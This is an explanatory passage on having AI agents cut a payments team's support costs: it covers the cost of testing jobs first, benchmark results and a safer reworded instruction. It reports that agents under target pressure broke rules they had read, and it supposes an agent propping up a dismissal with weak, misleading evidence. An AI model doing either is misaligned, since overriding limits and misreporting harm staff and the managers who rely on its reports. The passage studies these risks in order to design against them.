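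Suppose a company has 40 jobs it could otherwise do without, each costing $120,000 a year. Two of the people in these jobs have rare knowledge, and losing either would add $1 million to the cost of a failure expected once every four years. Keeping all 40 jobs costs $4.8 million a year and avoids expected losses of $500,000 a year, so cutting them all without checks would clearly be better than keeping them all. Testing each job first would be better still. If each test costs $10,000 and the tests find both people, the company spends $400,000 once. It then pays $240,000 a year to keep the two and avoids the $500,000 in expected annual losses, so the tests pay for themselves in about a year and a half. If each test costs $50,000, that would take nearly eight years.

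A capable agent may also understand what an instruction leaves out. A sensible manager wouldn't need a rule against dismissing the only person who can recover client payments. An agent that has read the team's messages and the report on the last failure might also see that this person should stay, and it could make similar judgements about thousands of employees whom no manager knows personally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* relies on this kind of judgement for situations that instructions don't address. If agents become good at it, detailed limits will mostly hinder them.

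The benchmarks only partly support this argument. Some models almost never broke a rule, so pressure to reach a target doesn't inevitably lead to violations. But the agents that did break rules had usually read them first, and many models could recognize afterwards that their conduct was wrong. They understood what the company wanted but gave more weight to the task. Better understanding would save the technician if the agent had only overlooked her role, but not if it knew about her role and still put the target first. An agent also can't infer from the records something that nobody recorded, such as her pause before a restart.

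A company can have an agent investigate without letting it make the decision. It could ask one agent to look for tasks that would fail if a particular person left, and have people check the most serious cases with a rehearsal. That agent should have no cost target, because a target would penalize it for finding dependencies.

### Rewording the instruction

For the payments team, the company could replace "cut support costs by 20%" with something like this:

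> Propose ways to cut support costs by up to 20% over the next year. A smaller saving is acceptable. Before proposing that anyone leave, move or work fewer hours, list the tasks that only they have done in the past five years, and give evidence that someone else can do each one without their help. Count $150,000 a year as the cost of losing the ability to recover a failed batch. Do not make any staffing changes yourself.

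The second sentence matters because in Unfinished-Bench, pressure to finish made violations more common even before the software had sent any agent back to work. The limits are in the instruction because agents obeyed rules in instructions far more often than rules in documents. With the price included, dismissing the technician costs $30,000 a year more than it saves, so an agent that follows the instruction must look for savings elsewhere.

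An agent could still undermine the instruction with weak evidence. It might report that a colleague had recovered a batch without the technician, when the colleague had only handled one easy case on a test copy that lacked the bank's software. The manager would have to ask what the colleague had done.
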